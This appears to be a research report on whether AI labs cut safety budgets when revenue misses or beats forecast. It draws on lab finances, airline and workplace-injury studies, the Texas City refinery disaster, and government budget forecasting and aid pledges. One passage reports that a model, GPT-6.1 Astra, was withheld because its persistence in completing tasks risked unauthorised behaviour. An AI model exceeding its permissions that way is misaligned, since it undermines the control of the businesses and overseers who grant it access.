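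Forlini suggests that slowing sales could be one reason for the investors' reluctance. If so, revenue and investment are weakening together, which is the worst case for a lab's cash plan. In the example, if revenue is 20 percent below forecast and the lab can spend only $30 billion of investors' money rather than $40 billion, the uncommitted money falls by 39 percent.

A large cash balance doesn't guarantee safety researchers any funding. Unlike with a reserve set aside for safety, every team in the company can ask for a share of it, and suppliers with contracts are paid first.

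### Is safety too small to be worth cutting?

A lab that misses its revenue forecast would save little by cutting safety. In the example, cancelling the entire safety budget would close only 15 percent of the $12.5 billion gap. In practice, the saving might be smaller. Anthropic's safety compute cost very roughly $245 million in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1 billion a year at that rate. If OpenAI spent the same amount and cut all of it, its projected cash burn for 2026 would fall by about 2 percent, assuming it could recover the money for the chips. Often it couldn't, because the chips are already under contract.

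A lab that misses its revenue forecast may cut safety spending even though it could save more elsewhere. A hiring freeze usually applies to small teams as well as big ones, and a lab can stop making grants within weeks.

Disappointing sales may leave the lab with spare chips for safety work, but other researchers want them too. According to 虎嗅网, the median OpenAI researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day in October at OpenAI's customer prices, up 62 percent from September.

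If revenue misses its forecast, a lab would probably move the chips that customers no longer need to whatever research it thinks will win customers back, unless it had agreed beforehand to give some of them to safety. OpenAI has already reallocated chips quickly for another reason. In August it moved Astra into more secure environments because of the cyber risk. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

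### Safety work that sells

Some safety work is well protected in a downturn because customers want it. The fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release is a good example. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A business that lets an AI agent into its systems has much the same concern. Investors may care as well. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said on December 3 that trust was their greatest concern, ahead of how the company would make money from its consumers. (Friar may have meant more by trust than the safety of the models.)

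Research on problems that will arise only in more capable future models is much more vulnerable to cuts. It doesn't make this year's product easier to sell, and a lab could cut it without reducing total safety spending by moving people and chips to safety work that customers will pay for. An outsider who saw only the total wouldn't notice the change.

The clearest sign of this kind of pressure at OpenAI is a memo to staff from its president, Greg Brockman. 虎嗅网 reports that until the company goes public, its most important measure of success will be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users. Employees are meant to prioritize whatever will raise revenue soon. A safety project that might bring benefits in five years, but not sales, scores close to zero on this measure. The memo doesn't show that OpenAI has cut any such project, and its safety teams may well have separate goals.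 Whether managers under this kind of pressure cut safety is easier to study in industries with longer records, such as airlines and oil refining.

### When revenue beats the forecast

Most outsiders, though, have expected too little of AI. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

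Todd also found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic about AI. This matters because a lab bases its budget on its own forecast, not a superforecaster's. OpenAI's fourth quarter fits this finding, but Anthropic is a large exception. It came close to its hoped-for 2028 revenue more than a year early.

A fixed safety budget can quickly shrink as a share of revenue when a company grows as fast as Anthropic has. If Anthropic had set a budget of $300 million at the end of 2025, it would have equaled about 3 percent of annualized revenue, which was then nearly $10 billion. Annualized revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October 2026 alone, and by the end of that month the same budget would have equaled less than 0.4 percent of it.

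Operating leverage also magnifies the effect of revenue above forecast. If the invented lab takes in $75 billion, 20 percent more than it forecast, it has $30 billion left after contracts instead of $17.5 billion. A fixed safety budget of $1.88 billion falls from 10.7 percent of the uncommitted money to about 6 percent. A pledge of 3 percent of revenue would raise the budget to $2.25 billion, and a pledge of 10.7 percent of the uncommitted money would raise it to $3.2 billion. With a fixed sum, the lab can keep its promise and still spend all of the extra $12.5 billion on other things, including capability research.

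A falling share is more likely to do harm if revenue beat the forecast because the models turned out to be more capable than expected, or because many more people are relying on them. The lab then probably has more safety problems than it budgeted for, and has them sooner. If the extra revenue comes from something like advertising, which doesn't make the models more dangerous, it is fair to say that a falling share does no harm, since the researchers still have all the money they planned for.

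Higher revenue doesn't always leave more money for safety. During 2026, OpenAI raised its forecast of the year's revenue by about $5 billion and its forecast of cash burn by $20 billion, so its planned spending must have risen by roughly $25 billion. A safety team entitled to a share of what was left would have gained nothing from the extra revenue, because OpenAI planned to spend several times that amount on other things.

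A run rate can also rise faster than a company's actual revenue. OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue rose from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month, but the higher figure was extrapolated from a single day, Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days in the United States. A lab that raised its safety budget to match the higher figure could run short of money by January.

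## Do companies in other industries cut safety when money is short?

Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, and many don't track it. Economists studying whether companies cut safety spending in hard times therefore tend to count accidents. They usually find more accidents at companies with low profits, heavy debts or a financial target to hit. The differences are modest, mostly between 5 and 15 percent, and some of the evidence suggests the opposite.

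### Airlines with low profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared accidents at 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and taxes, as a share of sales) in the previous year. Accidents are expensive, so a same-year comparison could have made low profits look like the cause of accidents when they were the result.

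Airlines with margins 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could just about be zero.

The link between airlines' profits and their safety was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. That is hard to explain if the link exists only because some airlines have better managers, who both raise profits and prevent accidents.

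Small airlines seem to account for most of the effect. The estimated effect for them was two to three times the average, while Rose found no clear effect at large airlines. Accidents are so rare that this difference could be chance, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that end without serious injury or damage. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were less safe, because a careful airline may report more of its incidents.

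### Companies with heavy debts

Safety spending is tempting to cut because it pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to measure. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) starts from this idea. It matches US government injury records with company accounts for 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies.

When a company had about 22 cents more debt per dollar of assets (one standard deviation, or a typical difference between companies), its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5 percent. Earlier researchers estimated that government inspections ending in a fine had a smaller effect on injuries.

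Injuries rose with the debts of earlier years but were unrelated to later debts, so the injuries are unlikely to have caused the borrowing. But something else could have caused both. For example, a fast-growing company may borrow heavily and hire many inexperienced workers. Cohn and Wardlaw say that this part of their work is not strong evidence of cause and effect.

They get closer to a cause by looking at three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

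- In 2004 the United States briefly let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Injuries fell at companies with foreign profits, compared with similar workplaces at other companies.
- Credit markets froze in August 2007. Injuries rose at companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, which gave oil companies more cash for their other businesses. Injuries fell at workplaces that those companies owned outside the oil industry.

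The tax holiday comparison is the most convincing of the three, because injury rates in its two groups had moved almost identically beforehand. Injury rates in the debt comparison had not moved that closely, and the oil comparison includes only 19 oil companies. Even the tax result lost statistical significance in one of two models when Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces only within the same industry. Still, the three events affected different companies at different times, and each changed injuries in the direction we would expect if money affected safety.

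Cohn and Wardlaw calculate that a one-standard-deviation change in a company's cash flow would change its injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. The events they studied involved smaller amounts of cash, and by their figures the tax holiday reduced injuries by only about 2.4 percent.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace injuries increase after a company breaks the conditions of a loan and its lenders press it to cut costs. MIT Sloan's *Minimum Wage Increases and Workplace Injuries* finds that injuries also increase after the minimum wage goes up. The increase is concentrated in low-paid jobs, with little or no change in better-paid ones, which suggests that employers respond to a higher wage bill by spending less on safety or pushing people to work harder.

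By contrast, an older study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small, and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

### Targets that are just within reach

None of this involves a forecast directly. The closest match is *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017), which looked at companies whose profits met or barely beat stock market analysts' predictions. Managers have good reason to care about those predictions. eBay's shares once fell 22 percent after it missed a forecast by one cent per share, as the two researchers recall in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

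Caskey and Ozel studied injury records for 868 US companies from 2002 to 2011. After they allowed for other differences, injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher in periods when a company met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts than in periods when it missed them or beat them comfortably. About one in 24 employees was injured in the first kind of period, compared with one in 27 in the second.

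The extra injuries coincided with cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and with higher output per worker. Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts had fewer injuries, though they were presumably busy too, so a heavy workload alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The study can't prove that managers cut safety to reach the target, but it is hard to think of another reason why injuries would be highest at companies that narrowly beat their forecasts.

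Companies that fell short of the forecast had fewer injuries than those that only just met it. BYU reports a similar pattern in a study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 by Madsen, a researcher there. For every 10 percent that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident became 7 percent less likely. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that accidents rise as profits fall, but Madsen studied a later period and measured distance from a profit goal rather than profit itself.

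One explanation is that managers cut safety when the cut could be enough to meet a profit target. Suppose an AI lab spends $470 million a quarter on safety and expects its profit to be $50 million below what it has told investors. Postponing about a tenth of the safety spending would close the gap, but cancelling all of it would cover little of a shortfall of billions. So a small shortfall may threaten safety spending more than one as large as OpenAI's in late 2026, at least until the large one uses up the lab's cash.

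The effect was also weaker where injuries were more expensive for the company. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injury rates were nearly 5 percent lower in states where employers pay high premiums to insure their workers, and about 6.4 percent lower in industries with strong unions. Injury rates were also lower at companies that sold a lot to the government, probably because they can lose contracts over a bad safety record.

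Investor attention doesn't always harm safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) finds fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, and managers there are more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts can apparently press a company to meet financial targets and also notice when it neglects its workers. But Michaels (2025), who ran the US workplace safety agency OSHA from 2009 to 2017, describes how the chemical company DuPont cut costs and let its safety programme deteriorate while shareholders were pressing it for higher profits.

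### Injuries that nobody reports

Recorded workplace injuries usually fall in recessions, though we would expect them to rise if companies neglected safety when money was short. People may work fewer hours and more slowly when orders are down, and companies hire fewer beginners, who have more accidents.

Boone and van Ours (2006), in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*, offer another explanation, which is that workers who fear for their jobs don't report injuries. In data from 16 rich countries, they found that reported non-fatal accidents fell when unemployment rose, but fatal accidents, which are hard to hide, did not. They also found that working hours had no effect on the accident rate, although they should have if people were safer because they worked less.

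*Recessions are bad for workplace safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) examined accident reports and job losses among individual Austrian workers from 2000 to 2006. Workers who reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs later. When dismissals seemed likely, workers reported fewer moderate accidents, while reports of severe ones didn't change.

If workers at struggling companies hide minor injuries, the studies of debt and earnings targets probably understate the harm. But deaths at work did not rise with unemployment either, which counts against the idea that a downturn makes workplaces across the whole economy much more dangerous.

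### The Texas City refinery

A detailed investigation of a single accident can show how budget cuts led to it, which statistics can't. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) conducted 370 interviews and concluded that years of cost-cutting had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe.

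That day, operators were restarting part of the refinery after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate alarm failed to sound. The liquid shot out of a tall stack, fell to the ground and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Everyone who died was a contractor working in or around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the stack's drum.

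The refinery had belonged to Amoco until BP merged with it in 1999, and both companies had cut its budget:

| Spending at Texas City | Period | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| All capital spending | 1992–2000 | 84% |
| Capital spending on health, safety, environment and safe operation | 1992–2002 | 78% |
| Fixed costs, such as pay, training and routine maintenance | 1992–1999 | 52% |
| Total maintenance | 1990s | 41% |

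After the merger, BP's chief executive told its businesses to cut their cash costs by at least 25 percent in three years. One refinery manager thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut. The Texas City refinery came close to 25 percent, partly by spending less on inspectors, training courses, fire drills and safety meetings.

Some of these savings mattered on the day of the explosion. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulator to practise a restart on. Managers knew that the tower's gauge was faulty but hadn't had it repaired. In 2002 BP's engineers had proposed connecting the stack to a flare, which collects escaping liquid and burns off the gas, but BP chose a cheaper option.

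An internal BP study in 2002 found "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. Shortly afterwards, a senior executive in London told managers that the refining business was in "crisis mode" and had to curb spending. A plan for the refinery, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

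BP's refining executives asked Texas City for a 25 percent budget cut for 2005, even though the refinery had made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, its best year ever. The refinery's manager objected and got less than half of the cut restored. Some of the pressure to cut came from comparisons with competitors. A benchmarking firm's figures showed that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, so the refinery's managers set a goal of closing the gap.

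The refinery also looked safe by the measure its managers watched most closely, the injury rate, which it reported as its "best ever" in 2004. This was the only safety measure in the staff bonus scheme, where it counted for 10 percent and cost cutting counted for 50 percent. The injury rate mainly reflected everyday accidents such as falls, so it was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The share of agreed safety improvements that the refinery finished was a better warning. It fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and BP had dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003.

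The cuts also saved less than they seemed to. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, largely because equipment kept failing.

*CSB*, an article in the trade magazine EHS Today, reports that BP disputed the claim that its budget cuts had harmed safety. BP's own investigation did not list funding among the root causes. The CSB also found problems that more money alone might not have fixed, such as exhausted operators who had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Because investigators study refineries that explode, and not others that made similar cuts without an explosion, the case is good evidence of how cuts can lead to a disaster but not of how often they do.

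### Research budgets

Safety work at an AI lab is partly research, so what companies do with research budgets when money is short is also relevant. Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, followed about 13,000 French companies for roughly a decade. At companies that could borrow freely, research took a larger share of investment in bad years because they postponed other investment first. At companies with tight credit, research's share fell sharply in bad years and rose less in good ones, so good years did not make up for bad ones.

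Companies can avoid such cuts by holding cash. In *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing*, Brown and Petersen (2011) studied American companies during the stock market boom and bust of 1998 to 2002, when raising money from investors was first easy and then hard. They estimate that young companies used cash to remove about three quarters of the swings they would otherwise have had in research spending. Companies have good reason to keep this spending steady, because most of it pays skilled people who are expensive to replace.

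This is encouraging for AI labs with large cash balances, but it applies to research as a whole. A lab could keep its total research budget steady while moving people from safety to capability research.

### Trust-and-safety teams

Technology companies cut tens of thousands of jobs in late 2022 and early 2023 as advertising weakened and interest rates rose. Some of those jobs were on trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse on a platform, and on AI ethics teams. Twitter, now X, dismissed about half its staff within days of Elon Musk's takeover in October 2022, including most of a team that studied harm from its algorithms. Microsoft closed an AI ethics team during a round of 10,000 job cuts, while it was investing billions in OpenAI.

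Figures that Australia's online safety regulator later obtained from X show that by May 2023 the company had cut its trust-and-safety staff by 30 percent and the engineers working on trust and safety by 80 percent. It also took 20 percent longer to respond to reports of hateful posts. That spring, Musk said total staff had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, also a cut of roughly 80 percent. X therefore cut its trust-and-safety staff less than its workforce as a whole, but cut the engineers who built their tools by about the same proportion as the whole workforce.

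X had taken on about $13 billion of debt in the takeover, which fits Cohn and Wardlaw's findings. But Musk also wanted less moderation, and nobody can tell from staff numbers how much each motive mattered. Later changes at other companies were mixed. Microsoft said in 2024 that the number of people working on responsible AI had grown from 350 to 400. Meta broke up its responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI, while its profits were rising quickly.

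### What carries over to AI labs

A rich AI lab probably won't cut safety research sharply after a single bad quarter. It is more like Rose's large airlines, or a company with enough cash to keep its research going, than a small airline close to bankruptcy. The risk that a lab will cut safety to meet a financial target seems much more relevant, especially once the lab has gone public and has analysts' forecasts to meet. Texas City suggests that a target can lead to cuts even in a record year.

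A shortage of money could lead to deeper safety cuts at AI labs than in factories, because factories pay for many of the injuries they cause. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs a company about $99,000, partly because people want higher wages for dangerous work. Someone harmed in a cyberattack that an AI model made easier may not work for the lab or buy from it, so they can't ask for higher wages or stop being a customer. If Caskey and Ozel are right that companies take more care when injuries cost them more, labs will have less reason than factories to protect their safety budgets, except where customers, courts or insurers make them pay for harm.

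Harm from neglected safety research may also come years after the cut. Consultants who surveyed Texas City shortly before the explosion found that managers were more willing to skimp on maintenance because "the consequences might occur later, on someone else's watch". A lab's managers could easily think the same way about research on models that don't exist yet.

The 5 to 15 percent differences in these studies are in injuries, and nobody knows how large the cuts in safety spending behind them were, so the figures can't be used to predict how much a lab under pressure would cut. Researchers could detect such small differences only because workplace injuries are common, at about four per hundred employees each year in Cohn and Wardlaw's data. Catastrophes that happen once in decades are too rare to measure this way. An outsider trying to tell whether a lab is neglecting safety would learn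 more from its staffing, safety compute and list of overdue fixes than from its past accidents, much as the unfinished safety improvements at Texas City gave a better warning than its injury rate.

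## What happened when governments budgeted on optimistic forecasts?

Governments publish both their budget forecasts and their accounts, so anyone can check how far off the forecasts were. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, did this for 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments expected healthier budgets and faster growth than they got, and the gap widened the further ahead they looked:

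| Forecast made | Budget balance too optimistic by | Growth rate too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 points |
| Two years ahead | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 points |
| Three years ahead | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 points |

(GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a year.)

Errors are naturally larger in forecasts further ahead, but unbiased errors would fall on both sides and roughly cancel out. Frankel suggests that the distant future leaves more room for wishful thinking because it is more uncertain. American and British forecasts for three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3 percent of GDP, which was about the size of the two countries' average deficits, so both governments kept wrongly forecasting that the deficit would be gone in three years.

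An optimistic forecast lets a government avoid raising taxes or cutting spending. In 2001 the White House predicted budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to approve long-term tax cuts and more spending. The ten-year forecast soon changed to a deficit of about $5 trillion.

The three-year average may exaggerate the usual bias. For many of the European countries, those forecasts cover only 2001 to 2009, so the deep recession at the end of the period has a large effect on the average. Canada, New Zealand and South Africa, by contrast, were too pessimistic about their budgets on average.

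### Why forecasts get worse in booms

Frankel found that governments were most over-optimistic when the economy was booming. For each percent by which output exceeded its long-run trend, budget forecasts for three years ahead were too optimistic by roughly another 0.3 percent of GDP. Officials seem to have treated the boom as permanent. Each percentage point by which growth then fell short of the forecast worsened the budget balance by about half a percent of GDP.

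Forecasts were also too optimistic in slumps, when officials expected a quick recovery. It is hard to tell at the time whether a change is temporary, but governments tended to assume whichever answer made the budget look better.

Not all AI companies' forecasts have been too optimistic, as Anthropic's revenue shows. Still, labs are signing long compute contracts during a boom, and governments' long-range forecasts made during booms were their least reliable.

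### How a deficit rule can spoil a forecast

Countries that use the euro have agreed under the Stability and Growth Pact to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of GDP. Frankel found that despite this rule, their forecasts became even more optimistic in booms. For each percent of output above trend, their forecasts for two and three years ahead were too optimistic by about another 0.5 percent of GDP.

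A government with a deficit of 4 percent can respond to the deficit limit by cutting spending or, much less painfully, by forecasting that growth will bring the deficit down to 2.9 percent. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries with deficits above the limit forecast every year that they would get back under it, until the debt crisis of 2010 and in some cases even then. Economists who studied the pattern earlier called it "planning to cheat". The official penalty for missing the target was a large fine, but it did little to discourage the practice. Few people believed the fine would be imposed, because it would have increased the government's deficit.

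Governments made less optimistic budget forecasts when they had to show results. Frankel found no excess optimism in countries' budget forecasts in the five years before they joined the euro, although their growth forecasts were still too high. These countries had to report low deficits to join, so an optimistic forecast wouldn't have helped them. Canada's forecasts became too pessimistic after it strengthened its commitment to a balanced budget, perhaps because it wanted a margin of safety.

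The same distinction applies to safety pledges. If a lab promises to be on track to spend 10 percent of its compute on safety by 2029, it can keep that promise for years by publishing plans, but if it promises to have spent a given amount by December, it has to spend that amount by then.

### Taking the forecast away from the finance ministry

An outside forecaster has less reason to be optimistic than a finance minister, who has to find savings after publishing a gloomy forecast. Frankel's main example is Chile, where two panels of experts, instead of government officials, have estimated the economy's long-run trend and the long-run price of copper, the country's main export, since 2000. Those estimates determine how much the government may spend.

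Chile's forecasts have been too cautious, if anything. On average, its budget balance came out 1.4 percent of GDP better than forecast a year earlier, and its forecasts did not become more optimistic in booms. However, that average covers 1977 to 2009, and most of that period came before the panels existed, so Chile's forecasters may already have been cautious without them.

Limited evidence from elsewhere supports the same conclusion. In the Netherlands, a separate economics agency's growth forecasts have been realistic. One American study that Frankel cites found that the White House's budget office predicted growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the central bank and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress. The United Kingdom set up its own independent forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), in 2010.

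Independent forecasters make mistakes too, and politicians can manipulate the assumptions that forecasters have to use. Members of the US Congress have passed tax cuts with an expiry date while openly planning to extend them. The Congressional Budget Office has to base its forecasts on the law as written, so the tax cuts looked cheaper than they were. An AI lab could similarly manipulate an outside forecast of its revenue, for example by keeping a product in its official sales plan when it plans to withdraw it.

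### Spending that follows the money

A government that believes a boom will last has little reason to save the extra revenue. *When it Rains, it Pours* (Kaminsky, Reinhart and Vegh, 2004) studied 104 countries and found that public spending was procyclical in most developing ones, rising in booms and falling in downturns. Foreign money made the swings larger, as governments in developing countries tended to spend more when investors brought money in and cut back when they took it out. A government could therefore lose access to loans just when its tax revenue fell and it most wanted to borrow.

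*On Graduation from Fiscal Procyclicality* (Frankel, Végh and Vuletin, 2011) found that about a third of developing countries had switched over the previous decade to countercyclical spending, which means holding back in booms and spending more in downturns. Chile was the best-known case, helped by a rule that made it save copper windfalls. China's public finances were also strong enough by 2008 for it to spend heavily when the global recession hit. The United States, the United Kingdom and most euro countries had failed to run surpluses in the good years from 2002 to 2007, and felt that their debts forced them to tighten their budgets.

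According to Frankel, Végh and Vuletin, the escapers differed from other countries mainly in the quality of their institutions. The link between stronger institutions and steadier spending remained when the researchers allowed for other causes, such as a country's wealth or stability, and for the possibility that good policy improves institutions. In a 2012 version of the paper, Frankel and colleagues also give some credit to closer ties with world financial markets and to less volatile economies. "Institutions" is a broad term, so the finding doesn't show which laws a country should pass, but it does make it less likely that the escapers were merely lucky with their export prices.

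### What happens when a state can't borrow

Nearly all American states have a balanced-budget rule. The weakest rules apply only when politicians draw up or pass the budget. The strictest also bar states from carrying a deficit into the next budget period, so they still apply if revenue falls short during the year.

Suppose a state with a strict rule forecasts $10 billion in revenue and passes a budget of $10 billion. Six months later it has spent $5 billion, and officials realise that revenue for the year will be only $9.5 billion. The state can't borrow the missing $500 million. If it has no savings and can't raise taxes in time, it has to cut the whole amount from the remaining $5 billion. The 5 percent revenue shortfall therefore requires a 10 percent spending cut for the rest of the year, or a 20 percent cut if officials notice three months later.

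Poterba (1994), in *State Responses to Fiscal Crises*, measured how states reacted to deficits larger than they had forecast. The study covers 27 states with annual budgets from 1988 to 1992, when many of them ran into budget trouble. In the 1991 budget year, 22 states reported less revenue than they had initially expected. Poterba calculated how far each state's deficit would have exceeded the forecast without emergency measures, and compared that with the cuts the state made.

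For every $100 of unexpected deficit, states with strict rules cut spending by $44 within the year, and states with weak rules cut it by $17. Savings mattered about as much as the rules. States that had expected to end the year with savings below 2 percent of their spending cut $55, while those that had expected larger savings cut $25.

Only four of Poterba's 27 states had weak rules, so a couple of unusual states could have produced the difference. *The effects of state budget cuts on employment and income* (Clemens and Miran, 2010) used a different cutoff between strict and weak rules and added data up to 2004. It similarly found that states with strict rules cut about 47 cents per dollar of shortfall, while other states cut 7 to 14 cents. In 1991, for example, Mississippi and Michigan both faced surprise deficits of roughly $150 per resident. Mississippi, which has a strict rule, cut $46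 per resident. Michigan, which only had to close the gap in the following year's budget, cut $15.

Voters who dislike deficits may choose strict rules and would have demanded cuts anyway. But many of the rules are old, some more than a century old, so they are weak evidence of what today's voters want.

States closed the rest of the gap mainly by raising taxes the following year. They could also make a deficit look smaller by paying bills late, collecting taxes early or changing the assumptions behind their pension contributions.

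The published version of Clemens and Miran's paper, *Fiscal Policy Multipliers on Subnational Government Spending* (2012), concludes that balanced-budget rules make state spending substantially procyclical. But strict rules mostly bring cuts forward. States with weak rules made their cuts over the next few years, so the total over the whole business cycle was about the same. The timing may not matter much for a road-building programme, but a sudden cut to research can mean losing a team that takes years to rebuild.

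### Which spending gets cut first

*State Fiscal Adjustment During Times of Stress* (Clemens, 2013) found that states' emergency cuts fell mostly on spending they could easily put off, such as construction, equipment, and work on power plants, water systems and public transport. Areas of spending whose workers had a strong public-sector union largely avoided the cuts. The unions didn't reduce the total cut, so other areas lost more.

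Research on the safety of future AI models is easy to put off, and nobody outside the lab can fight for it the way a union would.

A ban on borrowing can't fully explain why states postpone this kind of spending. Mason points out in *Recovery from the Next Downturn May Depend on State and Local Governments* that balanced-budget rules normally cover only day-to-day spending and allow borrowing for investment. Yet after the 2008 financial crisis, state and local governments cut investment more steeply than other spending, and many chose not to borrow to keep building.

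Clemens also found that investment barely followed the business cycle in states where the legislature met and budgeted every two years. In other states, investment swung more than other kinds of spending. The two groups of states may differ in other ways, but the finding suggests that money is easier to protect when politicians have fewer chances to reconsider it. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, so its managers had sixteen chances to reconsider during a four-year pledge.

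### The case for strict rules

Strict budget rules seem to keep debt down. Rueben, Randall and Boddupalli (2018) review studies of American states and report that stricter rules are associated with less debt, smaller deficits and larger surpluses. One of the studies found that states with strict rules spent an average of $88 less per resident, though whether that is an advantage depends on what the money would have bought. In Poterba's data, emergency cuts and tax increases for the following year covered all of an unexpected deficit in states with strict rules, but only $79 of every $100 in states with weak rules.

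Lenders also have good reason to charge less interest to a state that must address its deficits quickly. Low debt is valuable in a downturn, as countries that had saved before 2008 found. A government that borrows to protect every programme this year may have to make deeper cuts later, when lenders are less willing to lend.

The evidence on debt has the same weakness as the evidence on cuts, because careful voters could be responsible for both the rule and the low debt. The benefit of a strict rule is also hard to separate from the harm, because making the state act at once both keeps debt low and damages spending that is easy to postpone.

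### A share pledge written into law

The British foreign aid target is probably the closest parallel in public budgeting to an AI lab's pledge to devote a set share of its resources to safety. In 2015 Parliament passed a law setting aid at 0.7 percent of gross national income (GNI), which is roughly the total income of the country's people and businesses. A minister who misses the target has to explain why. Doughty (2025), then a foreign office minister, reminded Parliament that the law allows for misses made necessary by economic circumstances, the state of the public finances or events abroad. These broad grounds give ministers wide latitude to miss the target.

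The government used it during the pandemic. In late 2020 the finance minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that aid would fall to 0.5 percent of national income in 2021, according to Civil Society's *‘Devastating picture’ as UK aid expected to fall to historic low*. A pledge to spend a share of income is meant to adjust automatically in bad times, and the recession had already reduced aid by shrinking national income. Ministers also cut the percentage, so the recession led to two reductions in aid.

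### The condition for going back to 0.7 percent

The government called the cut temporary and set two tests for reversing it:

- The government is no longer borrowing to pay for day-to-day spending.
- Public debt, leaving out the Bank of England's, is falling as a share of GDP.

Each year, ministers would compare the tests with the OBR's latest forecast. If they expected to pass both in the following financial year, aid would go back up to 0.7 percent. The tests would lapse for good once the government had spent 0.7 percent in any year (HM Treasury, 2021). The House of Commons approved the plan that July by a majority of 35. A minister later told Parliament that forecasts were improving and the government might pass the tests, in an answer republished by the website Parallel Parliament.

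UK aid spending has not returned to 0.7 percent of national income. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to restore that level "as soon as fiscal circumstances allow", and after winning the election it kept the Conservatives' tests for doing so. *UK aid on track to stay at 0.5%* (Merrick, 2024) reported an official forecast from October 2024 that the government would not pass those tests before the end of the parliament. The 2025 Budget repeated that conclusion.

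The tests were hard to pass partly because they had little to do with aid. Raising aid from 0.5 to 0.7 percent would cost around £6 billion a year, which is small relative to the public finances, but it had to wait until those finances as a whole were in order. The government could also pass the tests sooner by raising taxes, or fail them by spending more on something else, so a government that didn't want to restore aid could leave it at 0.5 percent indefinitely without breaking the promise.

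An independent forecaster could not protect aid from this. The OBR made it harder for ministers to misrepresent the public finances, but an accurate forecast made it less likely that aid would be restored. A finance ministry that tended to forecast too optimistically might have declared the tests passed and restored the money.

### The second cut

In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that aid would fall again, to 0.3 percent of national income in 2027. He wanted to raise military and intelligence spending to 2.6 percent of GDP and said that cutting aid would fully pay for the increase, according to the House of Commons' *UK to reduce aid to 0.3% of gross national income from 2027*. This second cut had little to do with a missed forecast, because ministers had decided that defence mattered more than aid.

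Prospect's *Foreign aid in numbers* gives an estimate for 2027 aid of £9.2 billion after the cut, compared with £15.4 billion if the share had stayed at 0.5 percent. The development minister, Jenny Chapman, called the lower level the "new normal", though officially the government still intended to return to 0.7 percent.

UK aid was 0.50 percent of national income in 2024 and 0.44 percent in 2025, according to Full Fact (2026), a fact-checking charity. The government plans 0.37 percent for the financial year 2026–27 and 0.3 percent for the year after. ICAI, the official aid watchdog, calculates in *UK aid spending to 2029* that aid will have fallen by 42 percent between 2023 and 2027–28. It found no evidence that anyone in government was planning for a return to 0.7 percent.

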